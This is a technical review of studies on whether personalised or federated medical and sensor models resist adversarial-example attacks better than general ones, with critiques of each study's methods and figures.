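An attack built on a centrally trained model succeeds 12 to 29 percentage points less often against a federated model than against another centrally trained one. The way two models were trained can therefore make them different enough to weaken an attack, even when they learned the same task. This supports the suspicion that Kim and colleagues' outsider had an advantage against the shared model, since the outsider and the shared model both used FedAvg. But attacks built on federated models transfer to centrally trained models better than attacks built on other centrally trained models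 do.

Li and colleagues also conclude that federated models withstand white-box attacks better than central ones of equal clean accuracy. On ImageNet200, the federated model kept 13.4% accuracy under attack and the central one 3.7%. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the central model usually had more room to improve when the team stopped training it. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the federated ResNet50 kept 36% accuracy under attack and the central one 23% when both had about 80% clean accuracy. When both finished training, the central model did better on both measures, with 89% clean accuracy and 46% under attack, compared with 81% and 39% for the federated model.

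### Does unlike data protect the victim?

Kim and colleagues found more resistance where clients' data differed more, but had no theory of how much difference is enough. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) offers such a theory. It studies FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalizes each client during training for moving its parameters away from the shared model. The attacker and the victim each use their own local copy.

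The argument has two steps. First, Xiong and colleagues assume that a small difference in parameters can produce only a limited difference in loss. If $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the parameters of the attacker's and the victim's models, the losses on the same altered input $x'$ satisfy

$$|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')| \le \iota\,\lVert w_A - w_V \rVert$$

where $\iota$ is a constant. If the bound is small and the attack produces a large loss on the attacker's model, it must also produce a large loss on the victim's.

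Second, they limit how far apart the parameters can drift. Both clients begin each round from the same shared model and take $m$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$. Let $D$ be the difference between their mixes of classes, found by adding up the absolute differences in the share of each class. If 80% of the attacker's recordings are normal and 20% abnormal, and the victim's are evenly split, $D$ is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. The bound then amounts to

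$$|\ell_A(x') - \ell_V(x')| \le \iota\,\eta\,D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l$$

$G_l$ is the largest gradient at step $l$, counting back from the last step, and $b$ is how quickly an existing gap between the models grows or shrinks. The penalty in FedProx reduces $b$, which keeps the models closer together.

This is an upper limit on how much the models can disagree, so it guarantees transfer only when the data are similar. When the data differ, the limit is loose and the attack may still transfer. The derivation also assumes that clients differ only in how often each class occurs, and that inputs within a class follow the same pattern for everyone. For a heart monitor, this leaves out the main reason for personalising, that one person's normal heartbeat looks different from another's.

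Xiong and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients. The gap between the attacker's and victim's losses did tend to widen as their mixes of classes diverged, with rank correlations a little above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. Attacks succeeded much less often as the distance between the models' parameters grew.

Yet training on different data did not usefully protect the ordinary FedProx models. Their clean accuracy ranged from 76% to 95%, and all four attacks reduced it to below 1%. Kim and colleagues' personalised models kept 13% on CIFAR-10, but FedProx deliberately limits how far models diverge, and the two teams used different attacks and budgets. Small personal differences from a shared model apparently don't provide enough protection.

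Differences between clients' data even seemed to weaken adversarial training. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, one FAT network kept 78% to 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the four attacks when clients were similar, but only 45% to 49% when they were dissimilar, although its clean accuracy fell by just 7 points. Kim and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with FAT becoming less resistant to insiders as clients became more alike. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues gave insiders the exact shared model, whereas Xiong and colleagues used transfer attacks and also changed the amount of local training between the two settings.

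Xiong and colleagues add a filter that splits each image into components and learns to weaken the ones that attackers exploit. Combined with adversarial training, the filter improved on FAT by about 5 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 with dissimilar clients, and by 1 to 3 points on images of house numbers. They did not compare it with pFedDef.

### Motion sensors worn by different people

The federated experiments mostly simulate different people by dividing up photographs. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) used recordings from real wearers. Its networks recognised activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from 2.56 seconds of accelerometer data. People move differently when doing the same activity, so models trained on different people might well learn different patterns.

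The team randomly divided the people in each of three public datasets into two halves. They trained one network on each half, using the same design, then built attacks on the first network and tried them on the second. The experiment therefore compares models of groups rather than individuals, and averaging over 15 people may remove much of what makes an individual's model distinctive.

| Dataset | People in the attacker's half | People in the victim's half | Victim's network on its own half | Victim's network on the attacker's half |
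|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI (phone at the waist, laboratory) | 15 | 15 | 86% | 62% |
| MHEALTH (sensors on chest, wrist and ankle) | 5 | 5 | 99.7% | 81% |
| Daily Log (phone and watch, everyday life) | 3 | 4 | 86% | 34% |

The accuracies are for unaltered recordings, and those in the fourth column appear to include recordings used for training. The drop between the last two columns shows how much the people differed. The drop was largest in Daily Log, where participants went about their usual day and chose where to carry the devices.

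Attacks that aimed for any wrong activity transferred well between the halves of UCI and MHEALTH and less well in Daily Log. Sah and Ghasemzadeh plotted these success rates but didn't give exact values in the text. They attribute the difference to attacks exploiting patterns that both networks have learned, with networks that fail on each other's people sharing fewer of these patterns. This explanation fits the three datasets, though Daily Log also has the fewest people and received no noise filtering.

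The attack budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.9 for each sensor reading, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the largest allowed a change of nearly half the full range. By comparison, the attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs by Li and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues allowed about 3% of the range.

How successes are counted matters because the victim's network already misreads many of the other group's recordings before any attack. The 2020 paper defines success as the share of all altered recordings that the target gets wrong. By that definition, an attack that did nothing would score 38% on UCI and 66% on Daily Log. *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2024) restated the measure to exclude recordings that the target misread before the attack. At least some of the 2020 results fit only this later definition. In a 2020 test between different kinds of classifier,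 one target misread 21% of unaltered UCI recordings, yet an attack on it scored only 7%.

Attacks that aimed for a particular activity, such as "sitting", mostly failed between the two halves, and in Daily Log none succeeded even with large budgets. Sah and Ghasemzadeh take this as confirmation that differences between individuals hinder the attacker. But targeted attacks also transferred poorly between different kinds of classifier trained on the same people. With a budget of 0.5, one standard attack built on a neural network caused the other classifiers to output "sitting" 25% to 42% of the time on UCI and at most 6% of the time on Daily Log. Its untargeted version succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on UCI and 52% to 80% on Daily Log. The study would have needed another pair of networks, trained on separate recordings of the same people, to isolate the effect of the person.

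Attack success varied more when the sensor was moved. Untargeted attacks built on a wrist-sensor network fooled a chest-sensor network more than 90% of the time at best, and targeted attacks did so up to 80% of the time. From chest to ankle, untargeted attacks succeeded at most 40% of the time and targeted attacks almost never. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that nearby sensors share weaknesses. From ankle to wrist, however, untargeted attacks reached 98%, although targeted attacks failed completely. In all three cases, the target network correctly labelled only 19% to 24% of the source sensor's unaltered recordings, so low accuracy on those recordings did not reliably predict whether an attack would transfer.

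Attacks between datasets combined all these differences. The best untargeted attack from UCI to MHEALTH succeeded less than 1% of the time with a budget of 0.25 and 40% of the time with a budget of 0.9. The best rates from Daily Log to UCI were 39% and 83% at the same budgets. Targeted attacks succeeded no more than 12% of the time in either direction tested. Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend that makers train on private data, since attacks were weaker when the two datasets were less alike.

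The 2024 version reuses the three datasets, division of people and clean accuracies from 2020, so it does not independently replicate the 2020 results. A closer test of personalisation would be to train a separate network for each wearer, then try the attacks made against each network on all the others. Peretti and colleagues trained separate networks for 15 people but did not attack them.

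## How training on one person or group changes a model's own sensitivity

Differences between models do not protect the wearer against an attacker who has the personalised model itself. Protection then depends on how much the attacker must alter a recording to change the model's output. Training on one person can increase or reduce that amount.

### Margins

The margin of an input is the smallest change that flips the model's decision. For a linear model with weights $w$ and constant $b$, under a budget that limits the change to each input value, the margin is

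$$\text{margin}(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The fraction divides the distance between the score and the decision boundary by how far the score moves when the attacker shifts every input value by 1 in the most harmful direction. The two linear monitors described earlier both placed a recording 5 points from the boundary. The absolute values of the weights added up to 1,000 in the general model and 2,000 in the personalised one, so the margins were 0.005 and 0.0025.

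Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. A steep gradient therefore indicates fragility only if the scores have not grown in proportion.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so an attack can only show that the margin is no larger than the change that succeeded.

### A general and a personal threshold

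Suppose a monitor reduces each recording to a single number and reports "abnormal" if that number is above a threshold. Half of one user's recordings are normal and all give 0.5, and the other half are abnormal and all give 2.5. The general model's threshold is 0, so it labels all of this user's recordings abnormal and is right half the time. A personal threshold of 1.5 classifies every recording correctly.

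With a single reading, the margin is the distance to the threshold. The personal model has a margin of 1.0 for both normal and abnormal recordings. The general model has a margin of 2.5 for abnormal recordings, but it misclassifies the normal ones even before any attack.

| Perturbation budget | Accuracy of general model (threshold 0) | Accuracy of personal model (threshold 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 100% |
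| 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 0% |
| 2.6 | 0% | 0% |

The personal model is better at any budget below 1.0, and the general model is better between 1.0 and 2.5. A study that tested only one budget could report either result. The general model's advantage at 1.2 is of little use to the wearer, since it comes from a monitor that raises an alarm at every recording.

Lowering the personal threshold to 1.2 would protect the abnormal recordings against a budget of 1.2 without reducing clean accuracy. But the normal recordings would then have a margin of only 0.7, so an attacker with a budget of 0.8 could get them misclassified. This user's two classes are 2.0 apart, so no threshold can give both a margin above 1.0. With a budget of 1.2, an attacker can make a normal and an abnormal recording give the same reading, and no model could then tell them apart.

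### Removing differences between people

Personal training can enlarge margins when people differ in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. Suppose a second user's normal recordings give −2.5 and the abnormal ones −0.5. No shared threshold can label both users correctly, because the first user's normal reading (0.5) is higher than the second's abnormal one. Subtracting each user's own average (1.5 and −1.5) puts both users' normal readings at −1 and abnormal readings at 1. A shared threshold at 0 then labels everything correctly with a margin of 1.0, the same margin that separate personal thresholds would give.

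Euclidean alignment does something similar for EEG. Let $X_n$ be a table of one person's signals in trial $n$, with a row for each electrode. The method averages the covariance matrices, which record how strong the signals are and how they vary together, and uses the result to rescale every trial:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n X_n^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_n$$

Euclidean alignment transforms each person's EEG recordings so that everyone's average covariance matrix is the same. It adapts the input to the person instead of adapting the model, and it needs no labelled recordings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Euclidean Alignment with Deep Learning for EEG Decoding* (2024) found that it raised the clean accuracy of shared models by 5.55 percentage points.

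Aligning brain signals also appears to help against attacks. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of brain-signal decoders. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, aligned the signals before training on altered examples, and report that both clean accuracy and robustness improved across five datasets and three network designs. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), a review from the same research group, calls alignment "essential" for improving both together.

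Many of these tests trained and tested a decoder on one person's recordings, aligned across sessions, so part of the benefit comes from removing differences between days. The budget also complicates the comparison, because Chen and colleagues set it as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation. Alignment stretches some combinations of electrodes and shrinks others, so the same multiple may allow a different change to the raw signal before and after alignment.

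### Learning resistance from few recordings

A personalised model usually has far fewer recordings to learn from, and resisting attacks can require many more recordings than accuracy on unaltered inputs does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each input has $d$ values, and the two classes follow bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, centred on opposite points. The researchers chose the spread so that a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered inputs.

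To keep the error that low when an attacker may change every value by up to $\epsilon$, the number of training examples $n$ must satisfy

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The upper limit is enough for a simple method that averages the examples. Below the lower limit, any learning method can expect to get about half of the inputs wrong under attack. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the budget quadruples the number of examples needed, and quadrupling the number of input values doubles it.

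Suppose a recording has 10,000 values, each averaging 1 in abnormal recordings and −1 in normal ones, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier that uses one abnormal recording as its weights labels more than 99.9% of unaltered recordings correctly, because most of the noise cancels when it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The margin, which is the smallest change per value that can flip the label, is the size of that total divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights makes this second sum larger instead of cancelling, so the typical margin is only about 0.25, and an attack that can change each value by up to 0.3 cuts accuracy to about 20%. If the classifier averages 100 abnormal recordings instead, the noise in each weight shrinks to 0.5 and the typical margin rises to about 0.99. Accuracy on unaltered recordings hardly changes,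 but the same attack now does almost no damage.

A personalised model could therefore reach excellent clean accuracy after training on a few recordings and still be much easier to fool than if it had trained on more. A similar gap appears with real images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 photographs. It classified about 87% of new photographs correctly without an attack and 47% under attack, which was about 50 points below its accuracy under attack on the training photographs.

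The theorem assumes that all examples come from the same population. A general model is trained on more recordings, but most are from people whose signals differ from the wearer's, and the theorem doesn't show how many of those would help as much as one of the wearer's own. Fine-tuning a general model on the wearer's recordings falls somewhere between training on many people and training on the wearer alone. Large amounts of data also give little resistance without adversarial training. The ordinary shared models that Kim and colleagues attacked were trained on data from 40 clients, and their accuracy under white-box attacks was 0%.

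Training on one person can raise or lower a model's accuracy even on clean inputs. *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that adapting an activity-recognition model to its user raised accuracy by 3.7% to 17.4% on three datasets. *LAtte* (2026) reports that, for brain signals, a jointly trained model did better than models trained on one person. The gap was smaller on a larger dataset, which the paper attributes to each person having more data.

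### How the inputs themselves affect resistance

One person's recordings may also be easier or harder to protect than the population's, even with equal amounts of data. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each of $d$ values. If the correct label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, a perfect classifier makes errors on a share $2\epsilon$ of inputs under attack. If it depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5, the share is at least

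$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

With 5,000 values and a budget of 0.05, the error rate is 10% for the first classifier and at least 98% for the second, although both are perfect on unaltered inputs. In the second case, the average is almost always so close to 0.5 that a small change to every value can push it to the other side.

Ding and colleagues then increased the saturation of real photographs from CIFAR-10, which pushed pixel values towards 0 or 1 but left the content recognisable. They trained and tested a new network on each version. Adversarially trained networks were 43.2% accurate under attack on the original images and 79.7% accurate on strongly saturated ones, although their accuracy without an attack fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Changing only the brightness curve of the images, as a different camera setting might, also changed accuracy under attack considerably.

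The distance between classes explains some of this, since resistance generally rose with it. But when Ding and colleagues rescaled different versions of a set of handwritten digits to have equal distances between classes, resistance still differed, with robustness scores of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6% in one comparison. A monitor would therefore probably be more resistant if its wearer's normal and abnormal heartbeats were widely separated, but measuring that separation would not be enough to predict how resistant it would be.

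The inputs alone can have this effect, so a personal model's resistance is evidence for personal training only if the general model does worse on the same recordings.

### False resistance in overconfident models

A model trained for too long on a few recordings can appear to resist attacks because its gradients have almost vanished. Once it labels every training recording correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by enlarging the weights. This makes the model more confident but may not change any of its decisions.

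In the threshold example, suppose the personal model computes the score $x - 1.5$ and turns it into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. The model gives an abnormal recording at 2.5 a score of 1 and a 73% probability of being abnormal. If overfitting multiplies the score by 200, the probability of "normal" falls to about $10^{-87}$. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the computer stores it as zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero too. FGSM then leaves the recording at 2.5, whatever the budget. But the threshold is still 1.5 and the margin is still 1.0, so lowering the reading by 1.2 would fool the model.

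FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone would not stop it. The attack fails when the gradient rounds to zero, or when rounding errors inside a deep network make its signs unreliable. PGD fails for the same reasons if it starts from the unaltered recording, but a random starting point may have a usable gradient.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced the effect deliberately in language models that classify text. They divided the model's scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities:

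$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)}$$

where $l_c$ is the score for class $c$. A temperature well below 1 makes the model more confident but never changes which class has the highest score. On film reviews, this raised accuracy under one word-substitution attack from 20.42% to 59.29%, while clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%. The attack chooses words by watching how the predicted probability changes, and there was little change to see once average confidence had risen from 97% to 99.98%. Some methods of adversarial training produced similar overconfidence by accident. When Raina and colleagues corrected the temperature before attacking, most of the apparent resistance disappeared.

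False resistance has misled specialists before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. Several checks can expose the problem in a personalised model:

- Attack the model again after raising the temperature, or compute the gradient from the scores instead of the probabilities. A large fall in accuracy means that the earlier attack was failing for numerical reasons.
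- Count the recordings on which the gradient is exactly zero.
- Try attacks that use only the model's answers, and attacks built on the general model. If these succeed where a white-box attack fails, the white-box attack is not finding the model's weaknesses.
- Look at how much further accuracy falls when PGD replaces FGSM. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a large fall is suspicious.

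Passing these checks does not prove that a model is resistant. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues do not catch every case of gradient obfuscation, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

### Separate models for women and men

In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) attacked models specialised by sex. The models used only age, smoking and existing illnesses to predict which of 1,006 adults treated for COVID-19 by a Moscow hospital network would have lasting symptoms about six months later. Lasting symptoms affected 53.9% of the 510 women and 39.1% of the 496 men.

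The team trained separate models on each sex and tested each model on both. The best-performing model type was a graph neural network, which represents relationships between variables as a network. The table gives its average AUC over five test folds, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the standard deviation across folds.

| Training → test patients | No attack | FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | PGD, stated $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
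|---|---|---|---|
| Women → women | 0.582 ± 0.062 | 0.466 ± 0.122 | 0.536 ± 0.061 |
| Women → men | 0.587 ± 0.064 | 0.504 ± 0.035 | 0.524 ± 0.042 |
| Men → men | 0.592 ± 0.048 | 0.525 ± 0.036 | 0.550 ± 0.058 |
| Men → women | 0.596 ± 0.076 | 0.515 ± 0.071 | 0.535 ± 0.072 |

The results are weak evidence that either the model trained on women or the model trained on men is more sensitive than the other, because the differences are small compared with the variation between folds. When each model was tested on patients of its own sex, FGSM lowered the AUC of the women's model by 0.116 and that of the men's model by 0.067, but the patients differed as well as the models. When both models were tested on the same patients under FGSM, the men's model had a higher AUC on women (0.515 against 0.466) and a slightly higher one on men (0.525 against 0.504). Under PGD, the two models were practically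 equal on women.

The study cannot show whether specialisation made the models easier or harder to fool, because Krivonosov and colleagues did not train or attack a pooled model. They chose separate models to let differences between the sexes emerge. A direct comparison should include a pooled model trained on only about 500 patients, since one trained on all the patients would have twice as much data as either specialised model.

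The PGD attack may have been weaker than its budget of 0.3 allowed. It took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move at most $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$ from its starting point. It could not use the full budget unless it started at a random point within it, and the paper does not mention a random start. Schmidt and colleagues set the step size to $2.5\,\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, which would have been 0.0375 here and let PGD cover 0.3 in eight steps.

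However, PGD did less damage than FGSM, leaving a higher AUC in all four tests. The short steps don't explain this, because PGD could still move each value twice as far as FGSM could. A stronger attack doing less damage is one sign of unusable gradients, though the cause could also be an error in setting up the attack. Either way, the PGD results probably understate how sensitive these models are.

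The models also had little predictive ability to lose, since an AUC of 0.59 is close to guessing. Tapal and Bagley had the same problem when they tested an EEG identity check on recordings from a later session. Attackers almost never succeeded against one classifier on two datasets, but Tapal and Bagley did not count this as stability because its equal error rate was already 46% to 50% without an attack. An effective attack on the post-COVID models should also have made healthy patients look riskier than ill ones, pushing the AUC well below 0.5, as happened with the retina networks. None of the averages fell below 0.466.

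The budget is also hard to relate to real patients. Krivonosov and colleagues say the changes imitate laboratory measurement noise, but the models used no laboratory measurements. Age is the only continuous variable, and a diagnosis is either present or absent. A more realistic attack would limit how many diagnoses someone could add to or delete from the record.

Cong and colleagues (2026) attacked brain-signal decoders trained on the person they were tested on and decoders trained on other people. Their emotion results resemble the threshold example. Among decoders whose whole network was retrained, those trained on the same person averaged 82% balanced accuracy before the attack and 60% after it, while those trained on other people averaged 54% and 47%. The personal decoders were more accurate under attack but also lost more accuracy. These were transfer attacks on different test inputs,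 so an attack using the decoders' own gradients could give a different result.

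## Patient-specific models for heart signals and blood glucose

In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues compared a general heart-signal model with versions tuned to single patients. They report that the personalised models held up better under attack, but their paper leaves out most of the measurements that would confirm this. A blood glucose study from the same year gives usable attack results, but their relevance to personalisation is less clear.

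### A heart-signal network tuned to one patient

Chatterjee and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer network designed for images, on recordings from PTB-XL, then fine-tuned it on one patient's data. They tested the general and personalised models on the same recordings, altered with FGSM. They report that the personalised model stayed accurate while the general model gave wrong answers. In their conclusion, they attribute this to the "divergence in characteristics between patient-specific data and generalized data models".

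The team also tried to make the personalised model "unlearn" the patient's data, so that nobody could recover those data from it. One method continues training the personalised model on everything except the patient's recordings. The other trains a new "student" network to imitate the original on artificial examples, with a filter that holds back whatever the student should not learn. The paper gives these accuracies:

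| Model | Unlearning by further training | Unlearning with a student network |
|---|---|---|
| General | 54% | 62% |
| Personalised | 58% | 67.23% |
| Unlearned | 58% | 65.76% |

These appear to be accuracies on unaltered recordings. The paper has no table of accuracy under attack and does not state the perturbation budget or the number of patients. It illustrates the attack with a single abnormal recording that a model labelled "normal" after the attack. The abstract says the experiments demonstrate that fine-tuned models are susceptible to FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the resilience reported later.

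The accuracies are also low. If the networks only had to choose between "normal" and "abnormal", as in the illustrated case, 54% is barely better than guessing. The paper also doesn't explain why the general model scores 54% in one setting and 62% in the other.

The unlearned model's 58% also casts doubt on the benefit of personal data. It is 4 points higher than the general model's score, but if unlearning removed the influence of the patient's data, that data can't explain the gain. Extra training of any kind might have produced it. Alternatively, unlearning may not have removed much of that influence.

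### A discrepancy formula without a baseline

The paper compares the models by subtracting one accuracy under attack from the other:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = R_P - R_G$$

where $R_P$ and $R_G$ are the accuracies of the personalised and general models on the altered recordings. Chatterjee and colleagues treat any positive result as a discrepancy that the patient's data caused. But the personalised model was already 4 points ahead before any attack (5.23 points in the second setting), and the formula does not subtract this lead.

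Suppose the attack spoils half of each model's correct answers, reducing the general model's accuracy from 54% to 27% and the personalised model's from 58% to 29%. The conditional attack success rate is 50% for both models, yet the formula gives a discrepancy of 2 points, down from 4 without the attack. A positive value is therefore not evidence of resistance unless the clean accuracies are reported with it.

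The comparison also depends on which model the attacker used to compute the alterations. In the paper's equations, both models receive the same altered recording, but the equations do not show which model's gradient produced it. If the attacker used the general model's gradient, that model faced a direct attack, while the personalised model faced only a transfer attack. A better result for the personalised model would then fit the paper's divergence explanation, but would not show that the personalised model is less sensitive.

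### Ten pieces of one recording

To get more examples for fine-tuning, Chatterjee and colleagues cut each patient's ten-second PTB-XL recording into ten one-second pieces. They do not say how they divided these pieces between tuning and testing, so pieces of the same recording may have ended up in both.

The structure of the dataset makes this likely if they tested the models on the patients' own data. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) report in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* that the collection has 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. Only 2,952 of these recordings are beyond a patient's first, so at least 84% of patients have exactly one. The proportion is almost the same in the corrected release, which has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients after the removal of duplicates, according to *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing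 for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis*. If a patient has one recording, a model tuned to that patient can only be tested on their data from the same ten-second recording.

PTB-XL's official split into training, validation and test sets keeps all of a patient's recordings in the same set. *MSCA-Mamba*, a study of a compact network for reading ECGs, uses this split to limit leakage between training and testing. The split suits a general model, which should be tested on new patients. But a personalised model has to be trained and tested on the same patient, so it needs a second recording of that patient.

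Neighbouring seconds of one recording look alike and presumably share a label, because the cardiologists who annotated PTB-XL labelled whole recordings. A network tuned on seven pieces of an abnormal recording could therefore classify the other three correctly by labelling every input abnormal. No alteration to an input would change its output, so it would seem completely resistant to attack.

The paper's loss plots are consistent with this kind of memorising. The personalised model's loss was much lower on the patients' data than on the test data, as expected if it had trained on those patients' recordings. FGSM can also fail on such recordings because the gradients are nearly zero, which would again look like resistance.

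PTB-XL could support a better experiment. Researchers could take up to 2,952 patients with at least two recordings each, tune a model for each patient on one recording and attack it on another. They would need to compute PGD attacks separately for the general and personalised models and report both models' accuracy before and after the attacks.

### Fooling a model and exposing its data

The ECG paper is confusing largely because it uses "attack" both for altering a recording to cause a wrong diagnosis and for finding out which recordings a model was trained on, which could reveal a patient's heart condition to an insurer. The wider use has precedent, since *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) counts leaks of training data among adversarial attacks. But a model that resists one kind of attack well can still be vulnerable to the other.

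Chatterjee and colleagues use FGSM for both purposes. They look for altered recordings that the personalised model gets right and the general model gets wrong, and take these to be the patient's training data. On this view, the personalised model's resilience is a privacy leak, and the stated aim of unlearning is to reduce $\Delta\text{Acc}$ to zero. A model unlearned to that point would be no more accurate under attack than the general model, so it would lose any extra protection against wrong diagnoses.

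The method would also be an unreliable way to find training data, because ordinary disagreement between the two models doesn't show that a recording was in the training set. If the 54% and 58% refer to the same recordings, the personalised model is right and the general model wrong on at least 4% of them before any alteration. The share could be as high as 46% if the two models make very different mistakes.

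The conclusion attributes protection first to the differences between personal and general data, then to the unlearned model becoming more like the general model. Both could be true if the differences in data prevent wrong diagnoses and the similarity between models hides the patient's data. The paper offers some evidence that the models became similar, since their losses on the patients' recordings had similar spreads. Medical unlearning is more often tested with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether particular data were used in training. In *Forget-MI*, Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues report that their unlearning method lowered a measure of this attacker's ability by 0.202. Even a perfect result on such a test would not show whether a small change to the wearer's recording could still cause a wrong diagnosis.

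### False readings from a glucose sensor

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes and sends the readings to a phone by Bluetooth. A model forecasts the glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and an app uses the forecast to recommend an insulin dose. If the model wrongly forecasts high glucose, the app may recommend insulin the patient doesn't need, and an overdose can be fatal.

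Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, simulated an attacker who intercepts the Bluetooth link and changes the sensor readings. The attacker can read the patient's meals and insulin doses from a compromised phone but can't alter them, and doesn't know the model's design or parameters. The commercial app the team had in mind keeps its method secret, so they attacked a public forecasting model instead.

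That model comes from Rubin-Falcone, Fox and Wiens, in *Deep Residual Time-Series Forecasting*. Its input is one to three and a half hours of recent history, including sensor readings, finger-prick tests, insulin doses and carbohydrates. Elnawawy and colleagues used six personalised models, one for each patient, and an aggregate model trained on all six patients. They describe each personalised model as trained on the patient's data, but Rubin-Falcone and colleagues had started with a large collection of other people's data, then trained a "global" model on the six patients, and finally fine-tuned it to each one. If Elnawawy and colleagues followed the same procedure, their personalised and aggregate models share most of their training.

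The attack used a tool called URET, which tries many changes to the readings and keeps those that move the forecast furthest towards the attacker's goal. The false readings had to lie between 125 and 499 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for fasting patients, and between 180 and 499 mg/dL for patients who had eaten two hours earlier. Elnawawy and colleagues count glucose above these lower limits as high, and 499 is the highest value in the dataset.

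The table gives the attack success rates for the hardest and easiest patients to attack in each scenario. Each rate is a share of the cases in which the patient's glucose was actually normal or low.

| Real level → forecast level | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal → high, fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal → high, after meals | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low → high, fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
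| Low → high, after meals | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack succeeded more often in the fasting scenario, where a smaller change was enough. Results varied more between patients than between scenarios, especially for low glucose after meals.

Some of the successful attacks in the fasting case may be ordinary forecasting errors. Without an attack, the models' typical error was about 18 mg/dL. If errors are normally distributed around zero with that standard deviation, a patient whose glucose will really be 115 mg/dL gets a forecast above 125 about 29% of the time. The study does not report this base rate for each patient. Ordinary errors should matter much less for low glucose after meals, where they would have to exceed 100 mg/dL to count as a successful attack.

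### Personal and aggregate glucose models

Elnawawy and colleagues chart the six personalised models alongside the aggregate model, the comparison that would be most useful here. But they show the aggregate model as a single bar labelled "All patients", give no figure for it in the text and do not discuss how it compares with the others.

The aggregate model's bar could be roughly compared with the average of the six personal models' bars. Every patient has a personal model, so both would cover the same people. The average would have to weight patients as the aggregate test does, with more weight for those who have more normal readings. It would also have to exclude the aggregate model. In the charts of a 2025 follow-up, the bar marked "Average" includes all seven models, so the gap between it and the aggregate bar would understate the difference by a seventh.

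The bars do not show which patients gain from personalisation, because each personal model was tested only on its own patient and the aggregate result is not broken down by patient. The 28.0% and 100% success rates could reflect differences between the models, between the patients' glucose patterns, or both. Separating these effects requires the eight-cell design described earlier.

Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients' models are more robust because those patients have a richer history. The number of readings can't explain much of the difference in robustness, because each patient contributed about 10,000 training samples. The variety of the readings might explain it, but they did not test this.

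### When a false reading should change the forecast

A high attack success rate in this study does not necessarily mean that the model is fragile. The simplest forecaster predicts that glucose will stay at its latest reading. If an attacker changes that reading from 90 to 200, the forecast becomes 200 and the attack succeeds. But the forecaster's input would be the same if the reading were real, and ignoring a real reading of 200 would be dangerous.

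Researchers often want a model's forecasts to respond to its inputs. For example, *Global Deep Forecasting with Patient-Specific Pharmacokinetics* (2023) tests a glucose model by deleting the recorded insulin doses or multiplying them by ten. Predicted glucose rose without the doses and fell with the larger ones, which the paper presents as a strength.

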